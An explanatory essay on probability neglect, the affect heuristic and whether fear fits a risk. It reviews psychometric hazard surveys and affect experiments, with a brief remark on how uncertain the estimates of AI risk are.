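# Probability neglect, the affect heuristic and fitting fear of AI risk

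## Risk, feeling and the idea of fear that fits

Probability neglect is the tendency to respond to how bad an outcome would be with little or no regard to how likely it is. It is related to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is by how one feels about it. Both imply that a warning may cause much the same fear whether the chance of harm is one in a thousand or one in a million, a thousandfold difference that few people would overlook in a price or a distance.

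*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) explains the oddity with a lottery. Someone who imagines winning the jackpot pictures roughly the same scene whether the odds are 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000,000, but the scene changes if the prize drops from $10,000,000 to $10,000. The paper argues that feelings about the future respond largely to mental images, which show an outcome happening but not how likely it is. The same would apply to imagining a plane crash or cancer.

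The lottery example relies on the reader's imagination rather than on measurements, but Loewenstein and colleagues back it with laboratory studies in which people sat through a countdown to a possible electric shock. The volunteers' heart rate and skin conductance varied with how strong a shock they expected but not with its stated probability, except when that probability was zero. The claim is therefore limited. Fear does respond to the step from impossible to possible, but it responds little to the difference between one very small chance and another a thousand times smaller.

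This can happen even when a person knows the odds. Many people who fear flying agree that crashes are very rare, yet feel almost no fear of driving, which is more likely to hurt them. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe two parallel ways of understanding danger. "Risk as feelings" is the fast reaction that keeps someone out of a dark street, while "risk as analysis" is slow and uses logic and calculation. People process numerical probability mainly through analysis. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when the two conflict, feeling often determines what the person does.

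### Probability, severity and expected harm

Part of the confusion in arguments about fear comes from the word "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer in smokers; the cause of such an event, such as smoking; or the probability of one, such as a smoker's roughly 50% chance of having their life shortened by a smoking-related disease. Risk analysts also use the word for a probability multiplied by a severity, and decision theorists say that someone decides "under risk" when the probabilities are known. So a resident who calls a power station a big risk and an engineer who calls it a small one may not be contradicting each other, because the resident may mean the severity of an accident and the engineer its severity multiplied by its probability.

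Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The severity of an accident is usually measured in deaths, so its expected harm is the expected number of deaths. Mathematicians have calculated expectations of this kind since the 17th century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the use of the word "risk" for them to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear power. Expected harm is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

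A hypothetical dam has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing this year, and a failure would kill 1,000 people in the town below. A hypothetical roofing job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the one roofer who does it.

- Dam: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000 deaths = 0.001 expected deaths
- Roofing job: 1/1,000 × 1 death = 0.001 expected deaths

The figure of a thousandth of a death is an average over many repetitions. Across a million such dams, there would typically be one failure in a year, killing 1,000 people. About 1,000 people would also die across a million such roofing jobs, each in a separate fall.

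Now suppose engineers find that the dam is much weaker than they had believed and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year. Expected deaths rise from 0.001 to 1, but the mental picture of water coming down on the town stays the same. A fear that depends only on that picture also stays the same, so it was too strong at the old figure, too weak at the new one, or wrong at both.

The dam and the roof have equal expected deaths but differ in other ways that might matter. Each person in the town faces a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying, while the roofer faces 1 in 1,000, so the roofer has far more reason to fear for himself. The dam could also destroy a whole community, and someone might reasonably hold that 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate ones. Multiplying probability by severity reflects that view only if the measure of severity already includes it. Several philosophers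 have criticised the technical definitions of risk for leaving out things a risk assessment ought to include. One alternative drops probability and calls an event risky when it happens in "close possible worlds", which roughly means that little would have to go differently for it to occur. The encyclopedia entry objects that nobody has made clear how to measure the distance between worlds. People can at least calculate and check expected harm, and it is useful for judging whether fear is in proportion to danger, provided nobody treats it as the only thing that matters.

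### Affect, mood and fear felt in advance

Affect is a feeling that a thing or an outcome is good or bad. It can be very slight, and a person may not be conscious of it. Slovic and colleagues call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and point to how quickly a feeling comes with the words "treasure" and "hate". *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) treats moods and emotions as forms of affect. A mood is mild, lasts a while and need not be about anything, while an emotion is more intense and has an object, such as the thing a person fears.

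The source of a feeling matters a good deal. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine someone eating an ice cream in a park on a sunny day when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. The distress caused by the photograph is integral affect, since it comes from the thing the person has to decide about. The good mood caused by the sunshine is incidental affect. It has nothing to do with Rokia but may still change the size of the donation, because people tend to read what they are feeling as a reaction to what they are looking at.

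People can make the same mistake when they judge danger. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people read either sad or happy newspaper articles and then estimated the risk of various causes of death, such as floods and disease. Readers of the sad articles gave higher estimates. If a survey finds that people are frightened of a technology, their answers may therefore reflect some general gloom as well as their view of the technology.

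When experimenters drew people's attention to the real source of a mood, such as a rainy day, the mood's effect on unrelated judgements shrank or vanished. Västfjäll and colleagues infer that a vague mood can distort judgement more than a strong emotion, because people usually know what has made them furious and can discount it. The method does not work for everyone, though. In one study, chronically anxious people went on relying on their mood after learning where it came from. It also seems to correct the judgement without removing the feeling, which still showed in recordings of people's facial muscles.

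Loewenstein and colleagues also distinguish anticipatory emotions from anticipated ones. An anticipatory emotion is one that a person feels now about something that may happen, such as dread in a dentist's waiting room. An anticipated emotion is a forecast of how the person would feel later, such as the thought "I would regret skipping this appointment". Economists and decision theorists had long taken account of forecasts of regret and disappointment. They counted the future feeling as part of the outcome and weighted it by its probability, so someone who reasoned this way would give a one-in-a-million regret very little weight. Present dread is not weighted by probability in this way, which is why probability neglect is mainly a problem with anticipatory emotion.

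Their own small study of the link between worry and action shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. They asked 115 college students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, with a five-mile walk as the only alternative. The students rated how worried they would be if they stayed in the taxi and how likely they would be to get out, then guessed the same for the average student at their university. They rated their own worry at 3.71 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.16 for the average student, and thought themselves more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a bigger gap in worry also tended to see a bigger gap in action, with a correlation of 0.58, as one would expect if worry moves people to act. But the students were predicting the effects of a dread they did not feel, and a correlation between two predictions is fairly weak evidence about the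 effects of real dread.

Better evidence comes from a card game devised by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, which Loewenstein and colleagues also describe. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but contained occasional losses so large that anyone who stuck with them lost money overall, and the other two paid $50 and were safer. After some practice, healthy players showed a skin response just before they reached for a dangerous deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex showed no such response. They understood the game and wanted to win, yet they went back to the dangerous decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt. Fear in advance apparently helped the healthy players avoid the dangerous decks, and the patients' understanding of the game was not enough to replace it.

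Loewenstein and colleagues caution that fear helped in this game because the experimenters had made the frightening decks the losing ones. If the decks with occasional large losses had paid better in the long run, the fearless patients would have done better than the other players.

### Fit, and why persuaders need it

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really is as the emotion presents it. Admiration fits someone admirable, and fear fits something dangerous. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, holds that an emotion must also be in proportion to its object, so strong admiration for someone only slightly admirable does not fit, and neither does terror at a mild danger. Fit is separate from whether an emotion is useful or morally good to have. If a demon threatens to torture people unless they admire something worthless, admiring it would be prudent but unfitting. A newly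 widowed parent's overwhelming grief may fit the loss completely, yet it may be wrong to give way to it if that would harm the children. A fear that is far too strong for the danger of fire can still get people to buy smoke alarms, and a fear that fits its danger exactly can leave someone too frozen to act. Philosophers disagree about what else fitting fear requires, but Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, states the common starting point that fear fits dangerousness, and that dangerousness consists in a probability of harm to something of value.

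When danger is defined partly by probability, whether a fear fits depends partly on probability too. If someone fears a one-in-a-million chance of a harm as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm, it is hard to see how the fear could be in proportion both times. A range of strengths may be acceptable for any given danger, but if that range covered a thousandfold difference in probability, the idea of proportion would mean little.

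This has consequences for persuasion. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposes that manipulating people means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards those states ought to meet. For instance, a belief should be true and relevant, and an emotion should be appropriate to the situation. On this view, inciting an inappropriate emotion is manipulative even if the persuader tells no lies, and an emotional appeal is legitimate, as far as the emotion goes, when the emotion fits. This agrees with ordinary judgement about some cases that stricter views get wrong. For example, graphic pictures of what smoking does do not seem obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, examines the related claims that persuaders should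 win people over on grounds that help to justify their agreement, and that they need not be dispassionate to do so.

Fear of the right strength can still influence a decision it has no bearing on. In one of Noggle's cases, Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack brings them up while they are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that an anxious Jill will give in. Her worry may be exactly right for her job, but it is irrelevant to the holidays, and Jack is deliberately using this incidental affect to win the argument.

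Critics of the proposal object that nagging and peer pressure look like manipulation but need not produce any faulty emotion, so honest persuasion must require more than fitting emotions. Supporters also disagree about whose judgement of fit should count. A sincere alarmist is not manipulative if manipulation means arousing an emotion that the persuader considers unfitting, but may be if it means arousing one that is in fact unfitting. Noggle himself concedes that there are no settled criteria for which emotion a situation calls for, and that reasonable people differ over whether to respond with hope or worry.

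Under the proposal, anyone who sets out to frighten people for their own good still needs some idea of how much fear the risk merits. Because of probability neglect, even an accurate message can cause too much fear. A vivid and entirely true film about a rare side effect may scare its audience as much when the risk is one in a million as when it is one in a thousand. A dull description can cause too little fear. Loewenstein and colleagues note that flood insurance is notoriously hard to sell even at heavily subsidised prices, and they suspect the reason is that people don't picture floods vividly enough.

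Artificial intelligence is a hard case for this test because its possible harms range from a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine to human extinction, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst ones are. The encyclopedia's entry on risk contrasts a familiar machine part, whose failure rate engineers know from long use, with a new type of part, whose estimated failure rate experts must keep revising, and advanced AI is much closer to the new part.

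## Surveys of how people rate hazards

Much of the evidence on what makes a danger frightening comes from questionnaires that psychologists developed in the 1970s. People often felt that nuclear power was less safe than cars, although cars killed and injured far more of them, and researchers wanted to know why. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly. Their 76 respondents, who were members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) in Oregon and members' husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. This way of studying risk became known as the psychometric paradigm.

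### From ratings to factors

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with almost the same wording. They recruited 83 Americans online in 2013 and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions, leaving 75. One group judged only the benefits of the 30 items, and another judged only the risk of dying as a result of each one. The risk group ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20.

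Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. One scale measured whether people take on the risk voluntarily, and another measured whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once. The scale for gut dread ran from a risk that people can think about "reasonably calmly" to one for which they have "great dread".

The researchers averaged the answers, which gave every hazard nine mean scores. Many of these scores overlap. For example, people often rate the same hazard as both new and poorly understood. Factor analysis therefore replaces the nine scores with a few composite ones, called factors. Each scale has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two are correlated. The square of the loading is the share of the scale's variance that the factor accounts for. In 1978 the loading of involuntariness on the first factor was 0.89,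 so that factor accounted for 0.89², or 79%, of the variance in how voluntary the hazards seemed.

| A high score means the risk is | Unknown factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
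| controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The two factors were less distinct in 1978 than later accounts suggest. Gut dread and catastrophe were linked about equally to both, and lack of control was linked mainly to the unknown factor. In later studies, including a 1987 paper by Slovic, the dread factor covered lack of control, catastrophe, fatal consequences, gut dread and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covered risks that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. The 2013 results look more like this later version. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, drew on the same qualities for his model of public outrage.

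In 1978, nuclear power rated far above the other hazards on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor but was still extreme on dread, with average ratings of 5.97 for catastrophe and 5.28 for gut dread. Familiar hazards scored much lower on gut dread, with bicycles at 1.61, home appliances at 1.78 and motor vehicles at 2.56. The 2013 respondents rated the risk of dying highest for handguns, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, smoking at 56 and motor vehicles at 50. That order does not match the number of people each one kills in a year. The ranking of perceived risk changed little between 1978 and 2013, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two years.

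The last step compares the factors with perceived risk. In 1978 only two of the nine scales, gut dread and fatality, correlated significantly with it, each at about 0.65 in magnitude. In 2013 the two factors together accounted for 60% of the variance in average perceived risk. Hazards high on dread seemed riskier, as expected, but so did hazards that people thought were well understood. Smoking, handguns and fire fighting, all old and widely known dangers, scored high on perceived risk. The ratings of these 30 items give little support to the common idea that people fear whatever is unfamiliar.

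### Estimates of how many people die

A rating of risk can mix how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) measured judgments of frequency alone. In one experiment, 74 people recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated how many Americans die each year from each of about 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The table shows some of the first group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the pull of extreme answers). The last column gives the number of deaths that the local daily newspaper reported over 184 days in 1975.

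| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

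The estimates rose with the real figures, but far too slowly. This group overestimated causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that kill more. This pattern is common when people estimate quantities over a huge range, and it may have nothing to do with feeling. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore fitted a curve through the estimates and looked at which causes lay above or below it. The students put homicide, for example, at less than half its true figure, but their estimate was still about twice what the curve predicted for a cause that common.

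Relative to the curve, people overestimated deaths from botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, cancer and accidents. They underestimated deaths from asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease, which the researchers described as undramatic, quiet killers. Both groups made much the same errors.

The researchers' main explanation was the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Press coverage could supply the examples. The newspaper reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides and gave homicide about 15 times as much space, although suicide was more common. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper also predicted people's departures from the curve better than any other single measure the researchers tried. Direct experience may also have played a part, since students are more likely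 to know someone who died in a car crash than someone who died of a stroke.

In a follow-up, the researchers warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgements, then had them compare pairs of causes of death. Overall, they did no better than students who had received no warning. Diabetes, for example, killed 95 times as many people as syphilis, but the original respondents put the ratio at 2.4 and the warned students put it at 9.7.

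The link with press coverage is weaker than the link with drama. The evidence for it is a count from one town's newspaper and a set of correlations, which cannot show that the coverage caused the errors. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, concluded that availability explains only a minor part of risk perception and that research had not clearly implicated the media. Pachur (2024) revisits the 1978 conclusions in *The perception of dramatic risks*, whose subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", sums up his view.

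Even if the original conclusions hold, they concern a different mistake from probability neglect. Someone who thinks floods kill more people than asthma, and fears them more for that reason, is responding to probability but has misjudged it. Correct figures might be enough to change that person's mind, but they would help much less with someone who already knows them and is just as frightened.

### Risk, benefit and liking

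Risky activities tend to be more beneficial, presumably because people would otherwise give them up. Yet according to Slovic and colleagues, the more beneficial something seems to people, the less risky it seems. They trace this finding to the 1978 survey of 30 hazards, *How safe is safe enough?*, but its abstract reports "little systematic relationship" between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically none, with perceived benefit accounting for 0.5% of the variance in perceived risk.

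The design of those two surveys may explain the discrepancy. Separate groups judged risk and benefit, so the researchers could check whether hazards with high average risk ratings had low average benefit ratings, but not whether a person who thought well of pesticides also thought them safe.

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) connected judgements of risk and benefit to feeling. As Slovic and colleagues describe the study, people also rated each activity on scales such as good–bad, nice–awful and dread–not dread. The inverse relation between risk and benefit was linked to the strength of these positive or negative feelings. The proposed explanation is the affect heuristic, by which someone who dislikes pesticides rates their risk as high and their benefit as low without having studied either.

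The same pattern would appear if people's feelings followed their judgements of risk and benefit. A person might read about pesticides, decide that they are dangerous and not very useful, and then come to dislike them. Another weakness is that one of the scales for liking measured dread, which is close to perceived risk. Later experimenters tried to find out which came first by giving people information about only the risk or only the benefit and seeing whether their judgement of the other changed.

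### What averages hide

The strong results of the hazard surveys come from averages. Individual respondents agreed only moderately. Agreement between their risk rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. Sjöberg's best-known criticism is that the psychometric model explains only around 20% of the variance in the raw, unaveraged data.

A made-up example shows how large the effect of averaging can be. Suppose each person's risk rating of a hazard equals the hazard's dread score plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent of one another. Suppose also that the dread scores have a variance of 1 across hazards and the deviations have a variance of 4.

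- Individual ratings: dread explains 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the variance
- Averages over 75 people: the variance of the deviations shrinks to 4/75, or about 0.05, and dread explains 1/(1 + 0.05) = 95%

Both percentages are correct. The 95% applies to differences between hazards in the public's average ratings, while the 20% measures how well dread predicts one person's rating of one hazard. An official can use the averages to predict which of 30 hazards will worry a town most, but they would poorly predict how frightened any one resident is.

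Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), defending the method in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accept that averaging hides variation among people and inflates the relationships. But they point out that most studies that stopped averaging also changed the question, from why one hazard seems riskier than another to why one person sees more risk than another in the same hazard. The weaker results could come from either change. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the usual factors explain more about individual participants than researchers had thought. This answers part of the objection, but the figures for averages still cannot be treated as figures for individuals.

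Sjöberg also doubts that the nine scales measure the right things. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he says that "tampering with nature", which the standard model leaves out, is an important influence on whether people accept a technology. Factor analysis can only summarise answers to the questions researchers chose to ask. When McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic had 68 students rate 65 threats to the natural environment on 30 scales, they found five factors instead of two. Repeating a survey with the same scales cannot reveal what they omit, which is why Sjöberg, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), is unimpressed by the many replications.

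The dread factor has replicated more consistently than the full two-factor structure. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied the nine scales to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. The scales did not always divide into dread and unknown risk as the theory predicts, but catastrophe, gut dread and fatality grouped together each time. Researchers who use similar scales for AI can therefore expect these three to group together, but should check how the others group.

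### Whether dread comes before judged risk

Slovic and colleagues later described feelings of dread as "the major determiner" of how the public perceives and accepts risk. A correlation between dread and perceived risk is consistent with this claim, but it would also appear if people dreaded nuclear power because they had first concluded it was likely to kill them, or if something else, such as distrust of the industry, raised both.

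The wording of the scales adds to the difficulty. Respondents rated how much "people" dread a hazard, so a calm respondent who knew that others were frightened could give a high score. The fatality scale measured how likely an accident or illness is to kill, which is part of the risk of dying. Some of its correlation with perceived risk may therefore exist because the two questions are similar. Sjöberg argues that researchers have not measured dread properly and that its influence is small.

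When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one regression, gut dread and fatality no longer significantly predicted perceived risk. Controllability did, but surprisingly, each extra point of control went with a perceived risk almost 15 points higher. These regression weights are hard to interpret because there were only 30 hazards and the nine scales overlap heavily. Neither the regression nor the simple correlations can show whether dread raises perceived risk.

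These surveys show that the hazards people rate as riskiest are often dreaded ones, and that annual deaths predict the ranking poorly. None of the surveys varied the probability of a harm while keeping the harm itself the same, so they cannot show how much a respondent's fear of nuclear power would fall if a reactor accident became a thousand times less likely.

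## Experiments on the affect heuristic

The hazard surveys did not establish whether feelings about a technology shape judgements of its risk and benefit or follow from them. The two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) addressed this question and became the standard evidence for the affect heuristic.

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) proposes that people attach good or bad feelings to their mental images of things. In this theory, someone judging nuclear power consults those feelings, which is quicker than weighing the pros and cons. The paper compares this shortcut to the availability heuristic. The important claim is that people use one overall feeling to judge both how risky nuclear power is and how beneficial it is.

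If so, information about only the risk should also change the judged benefit, and the reverse. The theory makes four predictions.

| What people learn | Effect on feeling | Predicted effect on the other judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is high | Better | Judged risk falls |
| The benefit is low | Worse | Judged risk rises |
| The risk is high | Worse | Judged benefit falls |
| The risk is low | Better | Judged benefit rises |

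Someone who reasoned only from the information would have little reason to do any of this, because a reactor's accident rate does not show how much electricity it produces.

### Rating hazards in a hurry

Feeling is faster than analysis, so we would expect people to rely on it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and eating beef. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

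Both groups tended to rate risky things as less beneficial, and the tendency was stronger in the hurried group. The average correlation between risk and benefit within a single student's ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was clearer across different students' ratings of the same item. Hurried students who saw more benefit in alcoholic drinks tended to see less risk in them (a correlation of −0.71), while unhurried students showed almost no such pattern (0.07). Averaged over all 23 items, these correlations were −0.37 for hurried students and −0.12 for unhurried students.

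The time pressure was fairly mild, with hurried students taking about 4.4 seconds per risk rating and the others about 5.5. The hurried students may have stopped distinguishing between the two questions and answered both from a general opinion of the item, so the result does not show that they were consulting their feelings.

### Changing one judgement with information

For the second study, Finucane and colleagues recruited students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives 213 in its method and 219 in its results). The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one type of text: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the federal regulators at every plant and stated that the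 Three Mile Island accident had harmed nobody's health, but did not mention any benefits.

After reading a text that described nuclear power's risk as low, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02. With three technologies and four types of text, there were 12 such comparisons. In 10 of them, the judgement that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction. Both exceptions involved texts that described the benefit as low, one about nuclear power and one about food preservatives.

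The effect is weaker in individual students. A text changed the judgement it was aimed at, in the intended direction, in only half of the attempts (331 of 657). In those cases, the other judgement moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The whole predicted sequence therefore occurred in about 149 attempts, or under a quarter. The roughly two-to-one ratio of predicted to opposite movements is enough to shift an average, but it is a poor basis for predicting how any one reader will respond.

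Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second study with the same texts and a much larger sample of 1,552 participants, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The original analysis treated a student's three sets of answers as if they came from different people, and its count of successes ignored the size of each change. Efendić and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for the similarity between answers from the same person or about the same technology.

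They again found a strong negative relation between the two judgements. When they repeated the original calculation across the 12 comparisons, the correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, against −0.75 in 2000. The average changes in the judgement that the text had not mentioned were:

- High-risk text: judged benefit fell by 1.01 points
- Low-risk text: judged benefit rose by 0.74 points
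- High-benefit text: judged risk fell by 0.62 points
- Low-benefit text: judged risk fell by 0.14 points, although the theory predicted a rise

The last prediction failed even though readers took in the text. They lowered their ratings of benefit considerably but did not come to think the technology more dangerous. Efendić and colleagues suggest that a low benefit may not stir enough feeling to affect judgments of risk. For example, the text on natural gas explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration, which is unlikely to upset readers. Another possibility is that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, since society has little reason to tolerate one that is both. In that case, they were drawing on knowledge about the world rather than basing both ratings on a single feeling.

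### Feeling or consistent belief

Researchers could choose between those explanations by checking whether the low-benefit texts made people like the technologies less, but neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendić and colleagues measured this. Both studies changed the information and recorded the judgements, so the feeling that is supposed to connect them is only inferred.

A rival explanation is that people try to keep their beliefs about a thing consistent. A reader who learns that nuclear plants are well run may conclude that the industry is competent and therefore probably useful. Some readers may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Others may subtract the risks before rating the benefit. The high-risk text on nuclear power mentioned waste that people will have to guard for thousands of years, and a reader could calmly weigh that burden against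 the benefits. Finucane and colleagues compare their result to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of something raises ratings of its particular qualities, and such an impression need not involve much emotion.

Efendić and colleagues did test one intermediate step. A statistical analysis indicated that the texts changed the second judgement partly by changing the first. One would expect this result whether people inferred a technology's benefit from its risk or a change in feeling moved both judgements at once.

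Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, ruled out a simpler kind of consistency, in which people adjust their second set of answers to match their first. They analysed ratings of 64 activities by 575 Swedish adults, some of whom rated only risk, some only benefit and some both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people gave the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both. People who rated only risk cannot have been matching their answers to ones about benefit, though they may still have held consistent beliefs before the survey.

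The surveys of 30 hazards found almost no relation between risk and benefit. The Swedish result also makes it less likely that this was merely because separate groups judged risk and benefit. The choice of items probably matters more. Many items on the Swedish list were plainly good, such as vaccination and reading a book, or plainly bad, such as taking ecstasy and having an affair.

Other evidence for the affect heuristic has the same gap. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues describe a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no possible loss, which people rated at 9.4 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 20. When the researchers added a 5-cent loss in the other 29 cases, the rating rose to 14.9. In a related experiment with 96 students, 33% preferred the original gamble to a certain $2, but 61% preferred the version with the loss to the $2. The researchers propose that $9 does not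 feel especially good or bad until people can compare it with 5 cents. Yet they had first predicted the result from a theory about how easily people can translate a payoff into a rating, with no reference to emotion.

*On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of attitudes to climate change, notes that much research assumes that feelings cause risk judgements rather than result from them.

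### Recalled examples

Efendić and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Keller and others in which photographs of houses in flooded areas raised people's estimates of risk. This comes closer to a test of feeling, because pictures can arouse feeling without presenting an argument. But a photograph of a flooded house also gives the viewer an example of a flood, so the higher estimates could come from the availability heuristic, with emotion playing little part.

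The two heuristics may also work together. Finucane and colleagues pointed out that the examples people recall can have feelings attached, so a memory of a neighbour's death from cancer might raise someone's estimate of the risk both because it is an example and because it is painful.

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to separate these influences in an experiment with 143 people. He asked them to recall either fewer or more people from their own social circle who had died of particular causes, and used images to vary how much affect the risks aroused. Recall had the stronger effect. People who recalled more deaths gave higher estimates of mortality and put a higher value on saving a life, regardless of changes in affect, media coverage of the risk or how long they took to remember. Affect still played some part, and Efendić proposes that recalling deaths changes how people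 feel, which then changes their judgement of risk. If recall also matters when affect is taken into account, this can explain only some of its influence. The sample was small for an experiment that varied two things at once, so the relative strength of recall and affect remains uncertain.

### Fear and anger about something else

Incidental emotion offers another test because it carries no information about the danger. The results for general mood conflict. Efendić and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Västfjäll and others in which a negative mood strengthened the inverse relation between risk and benefit. In their own data, the relation was stronger among people who reported a more pleasant mood, although few participants were in a bad mood.

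"Good" and "bad" may be too crude to describe emotions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices, much as happy people did. They explained this with the appraisal-tendency framework, which holds that each emotion brings its own way of interpreting events, and that people carry this interpretation over into unrelated judgements. Anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and fear with a sense of uncertainty and helplessness.

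Three of their four experiments compared people who were by temperament more or less fearful or angry. In the fourth, the researchers induced the emotions and found the same contrast. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) similarly reported that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid. Here, though, the emotion was about the danger itself.

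Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three experiments on temperament in a single survey of 780 Americans. Participants compared their own chances of experiencing 23 events with those of similar people. With the other emotions held constant, more fearful people were less optimistic and angrier people were more optimistic, as in the original 2001 experiments.

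The details are less favourable to the theory. Without those statistical controls, angrier people were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −0.15). People prone to anger also tend to be prone to fear, and anger went with optimism only when Lu and colleagues compared people with equal levels of fear and happiness. Even then, the link came from good events such as a doubled income. For bad events such as cancer or a car accident, anger went with pessimism, just as fear did. The 2001 paper had reported that anger went with optimism and fear with pessimism for good and bad events alike, so the replication did not support it on judgements about danger, which matter most here.

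Lu and colleagues also asked participants to choose between a pandemic response with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble. Angrier people were more willing to gamble, but fear made no detectable difference. The results for hope also fit the theory poorly. Because hope is pleasant but uncertain, the researchers had expected it to resemble fear when events were ambiguous, but hopeful people were more optimistic.

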